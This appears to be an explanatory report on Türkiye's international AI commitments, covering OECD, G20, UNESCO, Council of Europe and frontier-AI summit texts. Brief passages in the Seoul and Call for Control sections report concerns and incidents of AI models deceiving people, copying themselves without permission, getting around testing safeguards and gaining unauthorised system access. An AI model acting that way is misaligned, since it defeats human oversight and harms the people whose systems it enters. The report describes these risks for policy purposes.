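# Türkiye's international AI diplomacy: Bletchley, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G20

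## How Türkiye makes international commitments on AI, and what it wants from them

Türkiye belongs to four bodies that have produced general texts on artificial intelligence (AI): the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich market economies; the G20, a forum of large economies; UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture; and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. Since 2023, groups of governments have also issued declarations on the safety of frontier AI models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Türkiye endorsed one of these, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which Norway and Finland launched on 21 September 2026. It was not among the 21 signatories to the Council of Europe's AI treaty listed in a copy of the register saved on 23 October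 2026.

These texts commit governments in very different ways, which everyday language obscures. Newspapers will report that a country "signed" a declaration that nobody actually signed. Official documents can be just as imprecise. The *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2021-2025* (2021), written by the presidency's Digital Transformation Office and the Ministry of Industry and Technology, says that Türkiye is "a party to" the OECD's Recommendation on AI, although the Recommendation is not a treaty and therefore has no parties.

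### What each form of commitment involves

The G20 adopts its leaders' declarations by consensus, which means a text passes without a vote if no member objects. A government that doesn't object makes a political commitment, because it has told the other members that it agrees. The G20 has no founding treaty, permanent secretariat or inspectors, so follow-up depends largely on whichever member holds the yearly presidency. A member that does nothing faces little more than possible complaints at the next meeting.

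UNESCO's General Conference also adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence by consensus, but UNESCO's constitution legally requires every member to submit a recommendation to its competent national authorities within a year and to report to the organisation on what it has done. The recommendation itself is not binding, so a government could in principle report that it had done nothing and still be within the rules.

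Adherence is the OECD's word for accepting one of its Recommendations. Members adopt the text together in the organisation's Council, and a member that does not abstain counts as an adherent. Countries outside the OECD can adhere later. Recommendations are not legally binding, unlike OECD Decisions, which bind members. The OECD still expects adherents to do their best to carry out a Recommendation, and one of its committees reports to the Council on their progress and may criticise those that fall behind.

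Endorsement is an even looser commitment. A government publicly supports a declaration, usually one that a host country has drafted and circulated, but takes on no legal duty. Often no institution checks whether governments act on the declaration, and whether anyone returns to it depends on the next host. A government that does nothing loses some credibility at most. The host's list is the best evidence of which countries have endorsed a declaration, but its date matters because countries can join later.

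When a treaty requires ratification, a state joins in two steps. By signing, it shows that it intends to consider joining. It is not yet a party and does not have to carry out the treaty's terms, although international law expects it not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. It can wait for years after signing without breaking any rule. By ratifying, it agrees to be legally bound, and its duties begin once the treaty is in force for it. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members. Its parties must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. No court oversees them, and they settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, but a party that does nothing to carry out the convention is in breach of international law.

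Ratification also affects domestic law. Under Article 90 of the Turkish constitution, parliament must pass a law approving most treaties before they can be ratified. A treaty ratified this way has the force of law in Türkiye, and if it concerns fundamental rights, it prevails over any ordinary statute that conflicts with it. The Council of Europe convention is therefore the one commitment discussed here that a Turkish citizen might be able to invoke in court, once ratified.

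| Instrument | Date | Form | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | May 2019, revised May 2024 | Adherence | Not binding |
| G20 AI Principles | June 2019 | Adoption by consensus | Not binding |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | November 2021 | Adoption by consensus | Content not binding; members must report |
| Bletchley Declaration (UK summit on AI safety) | November 2023 | Endorsement | None |
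| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September 2026 | Endorsement | None |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention | Open for signature since 5 September 2024 | Signature, then ratification | Binding on states that ratify, once in force |

Bilateral agreements, which are important to Türkiye's current plans, do not fit neatly into this table. A "framework agreement" may be a treaty or a statement of intent, depending on its wording. A memorandum of understanding usually creates no legal duty.

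### Who acts for Türkiye

According to TRT World's *Türkiye's AI diplomacy* (2023), an article from the state broadcaster's English-language channel, officials from the Foreign Ministry, the Ministry of Industry and Technology and the Digital Transformation Office represented the country in international bodies dealing with AI. Türkiye's membership of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that the G7 launched in 2020, suggests how they divided the work. When the partnership accepted Türkiye in November 2022, the Foreign Ministry issued the statement explaining what Ankara hoped to contribute. The Digital Transformation Office supplied technical specialists for the partnership's work.

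That office no longer exists. It opened in July 2018, as Türkiye moved to a presidential system, and answered directly to the president. Presidential Decree No. 183 closed it, according to an audit of the office by Sayıştay (2025), the Turkish court of accounts. The audit dates the decree to 28 March 2024, which must be a slip for 2025, because it also shows the office spending throughout 2024 and carrying about 42 million lira into the next year. Çağlayan Aksoy's 2025 article, *The Law of the Algorithmic State*, describes the office as pivotal in coordinating the national effort on AI and still treats it as operating, so the date of writing matters for any source that describes it in the present tense.

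Part of its field has gone to the Cyber Security Directorate. Erdoğan signed a decree on 24 December 2025 that created a General Directorate of Public Artificial Intelligence there and added digital government to the directorate's remit, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President adopted Decree No. 192 amending the Presidential Decree*. Yazıcıoğlu, Işık and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for legal practitioners, found that the directorate was not yet fully operational and had published no regulation. Its AI mandate concerns the Turkish public sector rather than the negotiation of international texts in Paris or Strasbourg.

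The Ministry of Industry and Technology has gained the most from the reshuffle. It wrote the country's current programme, the AI Action Plan for 2026–2030 (Sanayi ve Teknoloji Bakanlığı, *Türkiye Yapay Zekâ Eylem Planı*, 2026). Under the plan, a National AI Board chaired by the president sets priorities, settles disputes between institutions and publishes an annual policy letter. A general directorate of the ministry serves as the board's secretariat and runs the office that tracks progress, where the Cyber Security Directorate also has a seat. The ministry also coordinates the plan's diplomatic work, while the Foreign Ministry still handles the formal side, since treaty negotiation normally runs through it. The president remains at the top of the chain of command, which on paper is tidier than the old one.

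### The goals of 2021 and the targets for 2027

International cooperation was the fifth of six priorities in the *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2021-2025*. The office and the ministry set three objectives for it: to take an active part in work on global data governance and responsible AI; to participate in cross-border projects, above all those within the EU's multi-year budgets; and to run joint projects with leading organisations and with countries of strategic priority. By the end of 2025, Türkiye was to take part in at least 100 cross-border AI projects and launch at least ten international competitions or project calls, and at least two international reports were to deal with responsible AI in Türkiye. Elsewhere in the strategy, the office and the ministry promised to contribute actively to the regulatory and standard-setting work of international organisations, but they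 set no numerical target for this.

The Action Plan took effect on 18 August 2026 through a presidential circular, according to *The Presidential Circular on the Türkiye Artificial Intelligence Action Plan Was Published*, a note by the law firm Moroğlu Arseven. By the end of 2027, Türkiye is to sign framework agreements on AI cooperation with at least five countries, according to *Türkiye'den yapay zeka çağına "mükemmel" adım*, a digest of the plan by the state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı. The agency's fuller account twelve days later, *Yapay zeka için "diplomasi trafiği" artacak, vitrin İstanbul olacak*, adds two more diplomatic targets for the same date. Türkiye is to sign agreements with at least three international institutions, which Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye targets 5 global AI deals by 2027* calls memoranda of understanding, and to secure mutual recognition or "conformity cooperation"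 for Turkish AI products and models in at least three export markets.

An exporter normally has to show the authorities in each market that a product meets local rules, which can mean repeating the same tests in every country. Under mutual recognition, the importing country accepts a certificate from the exporter's home country. Conformity cooperation is presumably something weaker, such as agreeing on test methods without yet accepting each other's results.

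The two lists measure different things. The figure of 100 projects would have measured participation by Turkish researchers and firms. The five agreements and three markets show what the government has negotiated and where companies may be able to sell as a result. The EU is also less prominent. The ministry still mentions Türkiye's place in the Digital Europe Programme and in EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership, but for shared data centres and computing it names the Turkic states, the Gulf countries and nearby partners. The 2027 targets do not include signing a treaty, and as domestic policy they create no obligations to anyone abroad.

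A ministry can meet such targets just by signing agreements, and the government has tried to guard against this. Anadolu Ajansı reports that signed agreements alone will not count as successful cooperation. Officials will look in each case for a concrete output: a technical working group, a joint test protocol, a mutual recognition mechanism, a joint call for projects, a framework for sharing data and computing, or something else that makes exporting easier. The rule is sensible but not demanding, because any item on the list appears to be enough, and a working group is easy to set up and can meet for years without producing anything. Much will depend on the yearly progress reports, each of which is to include an independent assessment from academia or an international organisation. Sanayi ve Teknoloji Bakanlığı promises the first within twelve months of publication, which would be August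 2027 at the latest, some four months before the diplomatic targets fall due.

### Regional partners

Much of the cooperation in the plan is through three groups in which Türkiye has more influence than it does at the OECD. The Organization of Turkic States brings together Türkiye, Azerbaijan and Central Asian countries with related languages. The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation has 57 members, and the D-8 is a smaller economic group of Muslim-majority developing countries. The ministry wants at least one regional AI programme under one of the three by the end of 2027, with at least 500 officials, researchers or entrepreneurs taking part in training and skills transfer. It also aims for framework agreements with two strategic partners on shared computing or data centres, and for joint data catalogues or programmes to adapt models in two sectors.

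Türkiye plans pilot projects in agriculture, energy, trade and industry with the D-8 countries. Work in the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation is to cover trustworthy and ethical AI governance, AI in public services and digital literacy. The most ambitious plan is to build a shared large language model (the type of system behind chatbots) with the Turkic states, covering the Oghuz, Kipchak and Karluk branches of the Turkic languages. Türkiye would start with at least two other member states, train the model on shared infrastructure and put a first version into production by the end of 2027. The partners still have to agree on who contributes data, who owns the model and who may sell it. According to Anadolu Ajansı, the general method is to try projects with a few countries first, then take what works to the larger forums.

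### A voice and a market

According to the agency, these efforts are meant to give Türkiye an active role in setting global standards, make it easier to export Turkish products and models, and strengthen the country's regional leadership. The plan closely links the first two aims. In his foreword, Erdoğan argues that countries which protect their data, build computing capacity and produce their own models will have a say in future decisions, which implies that influence follows from having something to sell. Mehmet Fatih Kacır, the industry and technology minister, hopes in his own foreword to see Türkiye among the countries that both attract investment and set standards.

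Sanayi ve Teknoloji Bakanlığı defines an "export-ready package" in the plan's glossary as the set of documents a model needs for acceptance abroad: safety tests, a performance certificate, a legal compliance file and a statement of environmental impact. Whoever writes the international standards decides what those documents must contain, so a government that argues for a particular test at ISO, the international standards body, may save its own companies money later. But under mutual recognition, a foreign regulator will accept a Turkish certificate only if it trusts the Turkish tests. The ministry is still planning the national test methods and certification standards needed for that trust, so Türkiye may well have to adopt other countries' rules before it can write many of its own.

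Selling Turkish models abroad is a newer diplomatic goal than shaping international rules. The 2021 National Artificial Intelligence Strategy did not include it among the goals for international cooperation, which it justified mainly by access to skilled people, data and infrastructure, and by the dispute between large technology companies and the countries whose citizens supply their data. The government now has a numerical target for exports but still has none for shaping rules. At the OECD, the G20, the UN and the standards bodies, it undertakes to submit technical opinions or position papers and to contribute to joint declarations or join working groups, but it does not say how many or what it would argue for.

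Most of the plan's sixteen actions concern training, computing, finance and procurement, and only one is about diplomacy as such. Daily Sabah's *Türkiye's AI strategy and the coming technological order*, an opinion column in a pro-government newspaper, nevertheless calls the plan a "positional declaration" in a contest over the international order. The column probably makes too much of the rhetoric, but it has some basis. Erdoğan himself tied political, military and economic power to digital sovereignty when he presented the plan in June 2026, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye sets new targets in artificial intelligence action plan* reported.

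Sovereignty limits how far Türkiye can act on either motive. Any sharing of data or computing with partners must respect Turkish data protection law, data sovereignty, reciprocity, national security, trade secrets and intellectual property. Most governments would insist on similar conditions, but these give Türkiye so many grounds for refusal that it could sign all five framework agreements and share very little under any of them.

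## Principles adopted by consensus: the OECD, the G20 and UNESCO

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* is the oldest general text on AI that Türkiye has accepted, and the G20 drew its own principles from it. More than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society worked out the main ideas in four meetings over the winter of 2018–19. An OECD committee turned their paper into a draft, and ministers meeting in the OECD's Council adopted the Recommendation on 22 May 2019.

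### What the OECD asks of its adherents

The first half of the Recommendation contains five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI systems. AI should serve inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. Those who build or run it should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy. They should be open about their systems, which includes telling people when they are dealing with AI and giving anyone a system harms enough information to challenge the result. The systems should be robust, secure and safe. Finally, builders and operators should be accountable for how their systems work, each according to their role.

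The second half is addressed to governments, which should invest in AI research, build up the data and computing that AI depends on, write rules that let new systems move from testing into use, prepare workers for change, and cooperate with each other. Much of this is loosely worded. For example, governments "should consider" long-term public investment in research, which they can do without committing any money.

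The OECD has revised the text twice. In November 2023 it rewrote the definition of an AI system to make clear that it covers generative AI. Under the new wording, a system counts as AI if it works out from its input how to produce a result, such as a forecast, a piece of text or a decision. In May 2024 the OECD added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. It also added language on misinformation, deliberate misuse and environmental sustainability, and urged governments to make their rules work together across borders.

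Türkiye adheres to the Recommendation because it is an OECD member, one of the 38 listed in the copy issued in 2026, so it had no separate document to sign. When the OECD (2024) announced the second revision, it counted 47 adherents, including the EU, a total consistent with all 38 members plus nine others.

The OECD's Digital Policy Committee must report to the Council on how adherents are implementing the Recommendation. The next report is due within five years of the revision, by May 2029, and later ones at least every ten years. Adherents don't have to file yearly reports themselves. For its first report, the OECD (2024) surveyed adherents, including about the opportunities and risks they saw in advanced AI. It concluded that they were implementing the Recommendation and that the text was a useful reference for national policy.

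Between reports, governments can post their policies in an online database. The entries under *AI initiatives from Türkiye* include the 2021 strategy, a 2025 ethics guideline for AI in schools, a tool that helps education ministry staff find legislation, and a language-learning app. They also include the government's medium-term budget programme, whose description does not mention AI. Other governments can use the list to learn what Türkiye has started, but not much about whether any of it works.

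Türkiye also takes part in this work as a member of the Global Partnership on AI, which governments merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024. The combined body kept the partnership's name and gave OECD members and the partnership's earlier members equal status. Türkiye already belonged to both the OECD and the partnership, so the merger changed little for it. In a submission to a UN commission on science and technology, Türkiye (2025) still listed the partnership and the OECD's network of AI experts separately among the forums where the AI institute of TÜBİTAK, the state research council, is active.

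### The G20 from Osaka to Chapel Hill

A month after the OECD vote, the G20's leaders met in Osaka and welcomed the G20 AI Principles. This mattered mainly for countries such as China, India and Russia, which are not OECD members. Türkiye had already agreed to more or less the same principles in Paris.

Later presidencies returned to the principles. At the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, leaders reaffirmed them, recalled what they had said in New Delhi and Rio de Janeiro, and welcomed the work of a task force on AI and data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit*. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* reports that the United States stayed away and declined to join the declaration, so the consensus covered only those who took part. G20 declarations have no list of signatories, so the evidence that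 Türkiye accepted this one is that it is a member and, unlike the United States, did not stand aside.

The emphasis changed when the United States took over the presidency. According to Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, a White House official said the country would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. In their *Innovation Ministerial Statement* (G20, 2026), they "acknowledge" the AI Principles, a weaker word than the "reaffirmed" of ten months earlier, and call on members to develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty. The different verb is weak evidence of a change in position, since ministers rank below leaders and the statement still uses the phrase "secure and trustworthy" throughout.

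The ministers also introduced the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, under which governments should fund basic research, help inventions reach the market, and use existing rules for each sector before writing new ones. *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı* (Gökkoyun, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said adopting these principles did not mean harmonising laws or standardising regulators. A government that wants to avoid committing itself to one regulatory approach can therefore accept the text easily. One passage also suits Türkiye's export plans, because the ministers recognise that AI could help trading partners compare safety data and avoid testing the same product twice, though they did not agree to act on this.

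There is little public evidence that Türkiye proposed any of this. Its G20 presidency ended in 2015, before the group took up AI. *AI laws and regulation in Türkiye*, an online guide by the law firm CMS, records that Türkiye gave speeches at the 2023 New Delhi summit on trustworthy digital government, the integrity of online information, and AI for sustainable development. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye sets out $10 billion AI investment goal at G20*, industry minister Kacır presented the AI Action Plan at Chapel Hill. He promised AI training for five million citizens within two years, and said that Türkiye would contribute to international standards for the safe use and development of AI. It can do so as a member of the joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission that writes AI standards. But presenting a national plan does not amount to proposing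 a common text. The G20 drafts its texts in private, so Turkish officials may have suggested wording without the public knowing.

Türkiye came closest to authoring an international text on AI at the United Nations. It co-sponsored General Assembly Resolution 78/311, on helping countries build AI capacity, according to a statement by its mission in Geneva published by the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China drafted the resolution, and more than a hundred other countries also co-sponsored it.

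As of 5 December 2026, the G20's leaders had not yet met under the American presidency. The G20 Research Group's *2026 Miami Summit* (2025) lists their summit for 14 and 15 December. Until then, the Johannesburg declaration is the latest text on AI that Türkiye has accepted at the level of heads of government.

### UNESCO's Recommendation and an unfinished assessment

UNESCO's 193 members unanimously approved its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021, according to UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025). The Recommendation sets out four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas (UNESCO, 2021). It is longer than the OECD text and in places much blunter. For instance, UNESCO states that governments and companies should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and the OECD text has no equivalent provision.

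Türkiye was one of the 193 governments that agreed to the Recommendation. All members could take part in negotiating it, but Türkiye does not appear to claim any particular role. Its mission in Geneva says that Türkiye supports the text, and the 2025 submission to the UN commission mentions only that TÜBİTAK's institute engages with it.

UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) sets out a questionnaire and consultation process to help governments apply the Recommendation. It covers a country's laws, society and culture, economy, science and education, and technical infrastructure. The aim is to find out whether existing laws and institutions can cope with AI and whether the country's systems fit the Recommendation's values, according to the summary in the GCED Clearinghouse, an online library on citizenship education. UNESCO and the government share the work of the assessment.

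Türkiye has begun this assessment but does not seem to have finished it. The Digital Transformation Office, the Ministry of Industry and Technology and UNESCO launched it in Ankara on 12 March 2025, followed by workshops with public bodies, companies, academics and civil society, according to TİHEK's *Participation was made in UNESCO RAM Türkiye Review Launch and Workshops* (2025). TİHEK, the national human rights and equality institution, sent an expert to a workshop on AI and public data. The consultations were to feed into a report on Türkiye, but the government abolished the Digital Transformation Office sixteen days after the launch. No finished report appears to have come out since, while Bangladesh's was online by November 2025. The submission to the UN commission that same month does not mention the assessment. The office's closure may well have caused the delay, although nobody in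 Ankara has publicly said so.

### Türkiye's eight principles beside the two lists

The *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2021-2025* lists Türkiye's own principles, and comparing them with those of the OECD and UNESCO shows where the ideas came from.

| Türkiye (2021) | OECD | UNESCO |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | No separate principle; risk management covers part of it | Proportionality and do no harm |
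| Safety and security | Robustness, security and safety | Safety and security |
| Fairness | Part of the principle on human rights and the rule of law | Fairness and non-discrimination |
| Privacy | Part of the principle on human rights and the rule of law | Right to privacy, and data protection |
| Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability |
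| Responsibility and accountability | Accountability | Responsibility and accountability |
| Data sovereignty | None | No separate principle; a passage under governance |
| Multi-stakeholder governance | In the advice to governments | Multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance |
| No separate principle; the environment is a value | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Sustainability |
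| No separate principle; "human audit" under accountability | Part of the principle on human rights and the rule of law | Human oversight and determination |
| No separate principle; training is a policy priority | In the advice to governments | Awareness and literacy |

Türkiye's principles are too close to UNESCO's to be a coincidence. If you remove sustainability, human oversight and literacy from UNESCO's ten and insert data sovereignty before the last one, you get Türkiye's eight in the same order. The four values match as well. Türkiye published its strategy in August 2021, three months before UNESCO's members adopted the final text, so the Turkish officials must have worked from a draft. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) was circulating by March of that year.

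Even the Turkish strategy's principle on data sovereignty has a close parallel in UNESCO's text. In explaining its last principle, UNESCO accepts that states may regulate data generated in or passing through their territory, as long as they comply with international law. The Turkish strategy uses very similar wording about data "produced in or passing through sovereignty areas". Türkiye mainly made the idea more prominent by giving it a principle of its own.

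Human oversight is the most important of the three omissions. UNESCO wants people to keep ultimate responsibility and says they should not hand life-and-death decisions to AI systems. Türkiye's strategy makes people and organisations responsible for how their systems work and calls for human audits, but it does not reserve any decision for a human. An audit can establish who was at fault after a machine has made a decision, but it doesn't stop the machine from making it.

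The OECD's influence is easier to see in the values. Türkiye's first value covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which is close to the OECD's second principle, whereas UNESCO's heading refers to human rights, freedoms and dignity. On transparency, the strategy gives people a right to know about decisions based on algorithms and to ask public bodies and companies for an explanation. The OECD wants people to have enough information to challenge the outcome, which the strategy's transparency principle does not mention.

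Türkiye made one more addition in the text under the first value, which is that developers should design AI "in compliance with national ethical values". The strategy does not define these values. *Yapay zekâ etiği ve kapsayıcılık* (Dinçer, 2026) analysed five documents from Turkish public institutions and found that recasting AI ethics in national terms was one of three main themes. It also found that diversity, fairness and inclusion were mostly symbolic in these documents, with few concrete mechanisms to support them.

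Türkiye repeated the same eight principles in its 2025 submission to the UN commission. It did not include the language on shutting down dangerous systems and on misinformation that the OECD had added by then. The *Statement of the Ministry of Industry and Technology* (2025), delivered to the same commission, lists only fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. It omits data sovereignty, the one principle Türkiye had singled out for itself.

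### What adherence changes at home

Türkiye accepted the OECD Recommendation in Paris in May 2019, and the domestic strategy it published 27 months later could not change that. The CMS guide observes that the 2021 strategy mentions the OECD principles but "does not formally adopt specific international AI frameworks". A few paragraphs later, the guide says that Türkiye "adopts the OECD AI policy". Both statements can be true, so the first is not evidence that Türkiye is not an adherent.

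It is unclear, though, whether adherence made any difference in Ankara. Türkiye has no dedicated AI law in force. A bill from June 2024 is still in committee, and CMS attributes the slow progress mainly to the few seats held by the party that introduced it. Someone in Türkiye whose loan application is rejected by an algorithm can turn to the data protection law, but cannot sue under the OECD's principle on transparency. The strategy is not binding either, so Turkish courts would be applying the same laws today if Türkiye had abstained in 2019.

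Adherence to the OECD principles can influence policy at an earlier stage, when officials decide what it should cover. Türkiye's AI strategy sums up the OECD's advice to governments under six headings: research, the digital ecosystem, regulation, experts, the labour market and international cooperation. The strategy's own six priorities match these almost one for one, which is decent evidence that the OECD text served as a template. But according to the strategy, European strategies, the World Economic Forum's advice and several international rankings use much the same headings, so Türkiye might have arrived at a similar list without the OECD.

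Shared definitions are probably the most practical benefit. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty both define an AI system in terms close to the OECD's. If Turkish legislators do the same, Turkish companies could tell more easily whether a foreign law applies to their products, and regulators could compare their rules without first having to agree on what counts as an AI system. Türkiye's laws could still differ from those of other countries. Kacır said in November 2025 that Türkiye would design its rules for its own needs, "not by copying others" (Daily Sabah, 2025), and the Recommendation allows this.

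Peer reporting is a weaker argument because Türkiye largely chooses what to post, and the next formal report may be more than two years away. Still, a government has some reason to keep its policies respectable if it knows others will read its entries, and officials can learn from what has worked elsewhere. The Action Plan's pledge to contribute to the OECD's work gives Türkiye more chances to take part but no further duty to report.

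A bill submitted to parliament in December 2025 shows the limits of these principles. According to CMS, it would require labels on AI-generated content and link spreading unlabelled content to the existing crime of publicly disseminating misleading information. The OECD's 2024 revision recommends action against misinformation amplified by AI, but also respect for freedom of expression. Supporters and opponents of the bill could therefore both cite the revision, and neither could get a binding ruling from the OECD.

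## Summit declarations: from Bletchley to the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The OECD, G20 and UNESCO texts cover all kinds of AI, including software that scores loan applications. A second group of texts began with a British summit in November 2023 and mostly concerns frontier models, which people might misuse or lose control of. Türkiye is listed as a supporter of some texts in this second group but not others.

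| Text | Date | Supporters | Türkiye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined later | Listed |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Not listed |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Listed |
| Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | 11 February 2025 | 58 participants | Unconfirmed |
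| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations by 24 February | Unconfirmed |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission president; 30 countries by 22 October | Listed |
| Paris declaration on AI safety and security | 9 November 2026 | 9 countries and 9 companies | Not listed |

### Bletchley, and the smaller meeting on its second day

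The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) contains the declaration's text and the list of countries attending. The governments saw danger in frontier models mainly from deliberate misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system might do something its makers and users never wanted. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI amplifying disinformation. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and added that the risks were hard to predict because nobody fully understood what these models could do.

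The governments agreed to modest steps in response to the risks. They would build a shared scientific understanding of them, and each would develop its own policies, which could differ with national circumstances. Those policies were to include more openness from developers, tools for safety testing, and expertise inside government. The governments also resolved to support an international network of safety research and to meet again in 2024, but they set no other deadlines. They assigned developers "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety but only encouraged them to be transparent about their plans.

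Türkiye appears on the list as updated on 13 February 2025. The heading above the names is "The countries represented were", so strictly speaking the list shows who took part. EDAM's *Yapay Zeka Güvenliği Zirvesi’den Beklentiler* (2023), a briefing by a Turkish think tank, reports that a deputy minister from the Ministry of Industry and Technology represented Türkiye. It does not name the official, and no Turkish speech from the summit appears to be public. The briefing also relays complaints that the summit neglected the harms AI was already causing and that it left too much to companies' self-regulation.

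On the second day a smaller group met to discuss safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists its members as ten countries, the EU and ten technology companies. Türkiye was not in it, and neither were 17 other countries on the Bletchley list, including China and India. The same ten countries and the EU later planned the network of AI safety institutes.

### Two Seoul texts with different lists

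The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced one text from leaders and another from ministers. Türkiye did not endorse the first of these, the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which came out of the leaders' session on 21 May. Its supporters were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU.

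In an annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders announced their ambition to develop an international network "among key partners". The members would work through AI safety institutes, public or government-backed bodies that test models and study their risks. The members might share information about what particular models can do, monitor safety incidents, and build tests and datasets together. Türkiye was not an initial partner.

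The next day, Türkiye did join the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), issued by ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative. The statement went further than the Bletchley text in describing what could go wrong. A model might help a non-state group make chemical or biological weapons, or evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

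Much of this had little bearing on Türkiye. For example, the ministers recognised their growing role in promoting outside evaluation of frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions", and Türkiye has no frontier developer. Two other passages are more relevant. Governments planned to share evaluation data through their safety institutes "or other relevant institutions", so a country could take part without founding a new institute. They also accepted that tests should reflect cultural and linguistic diversity. Türkiye could contribute tests in Turkish, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in Turkish.

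### Paris 2025 and New Delhi 2026

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) covers only civil uses of AI. DW (2025) reported that dozens of countries signed the statement and China supported it, while the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. At the summit, US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation would deter innovation.

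A week later, Ambassador Ertaş told a business audience in London that 58 participants had signed the Paris statement (*Opening Remarks by Ambassador Ertaş at The Power of AI*). The ambassador said Europe favoured more regulation and the United States focused on innovation, then turned to cooperation between Türkiye and Britain without aligning Türkiye with either approach. Whether Türkiye endorsed the statement is unconfirmed.

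The same goes for the New Delhi Declaration, which came out of a summit India held on 18 and 19 February 2026. Officially, 88 countries and international organisations adopted it, this time including the United States and the United Kingdom, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Three days later, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

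Only one of the New Delhi declaration's seven pillars is about secure and trusted AI. The others include science, economic growth, skills and wider access to AI resources. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) describes the contents as voluntary principles. Even a confirmed Turkish endorsement would therefore add little to what Türkiye had already accepted at the OECD and UNESCO.

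### The Call for Control

Norway and Finland made frontier risk a central issue again on 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly's high-level week in New York. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) opens with recent incidents in which capable AI systems got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. The leaders behind it insist that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control, and that people must develop and use it in line with international law.

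They make three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should develop and coordinate common standards, become more transparent, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
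3. UN member states should build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

The first 20 countries to sign were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, also signed. The United States and China, where the leading developers are based, were not among the first signatories.

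Foreign Minister Hakan Fidan endorsed the Call for Türkiye. Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates also endorsed it through their foreign ministers, and the other 17 countries through a president or head of government. A foreign minister can speak for a state abroad, so this difference should not be given much weight. Still, the Call carries the names of the presidents of Kazakhstan and Kenya, but not Erdoğan's.

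The list remained open, and by 22 October 30 countries and the Commission supported the Call, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Dışişleri Bakanı Fidan "Sınır Yapay Zeka Modellerinin Kontrolü" toplantısına katıldı*, which draws on Foreign Ministry sources. The agency presents Türkiye's early support as reflecting its principled position that AI governance should be human-centred, safe and inclusive. It also stresses cooperation through the UN and a Turkish role as a bridge between regions.

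### What Fidan and Kacır proposed

The agency reported that Fidan took part in the first online meeting of the Call's supporters on 28 October 2026, at the invitation of Norway's prime minister and Finland's president. His proposals are the most specific public statement of what Türkiye wants from frontier AI diplomacy. He asked for shared capacity to test and evaluate frontier models and to exchange information on serious incidents. To do this, he proposed opening the international network of AI safety and evaluation institutes to every willing country and writing voluntary guidelines to build confidence in critical areas.

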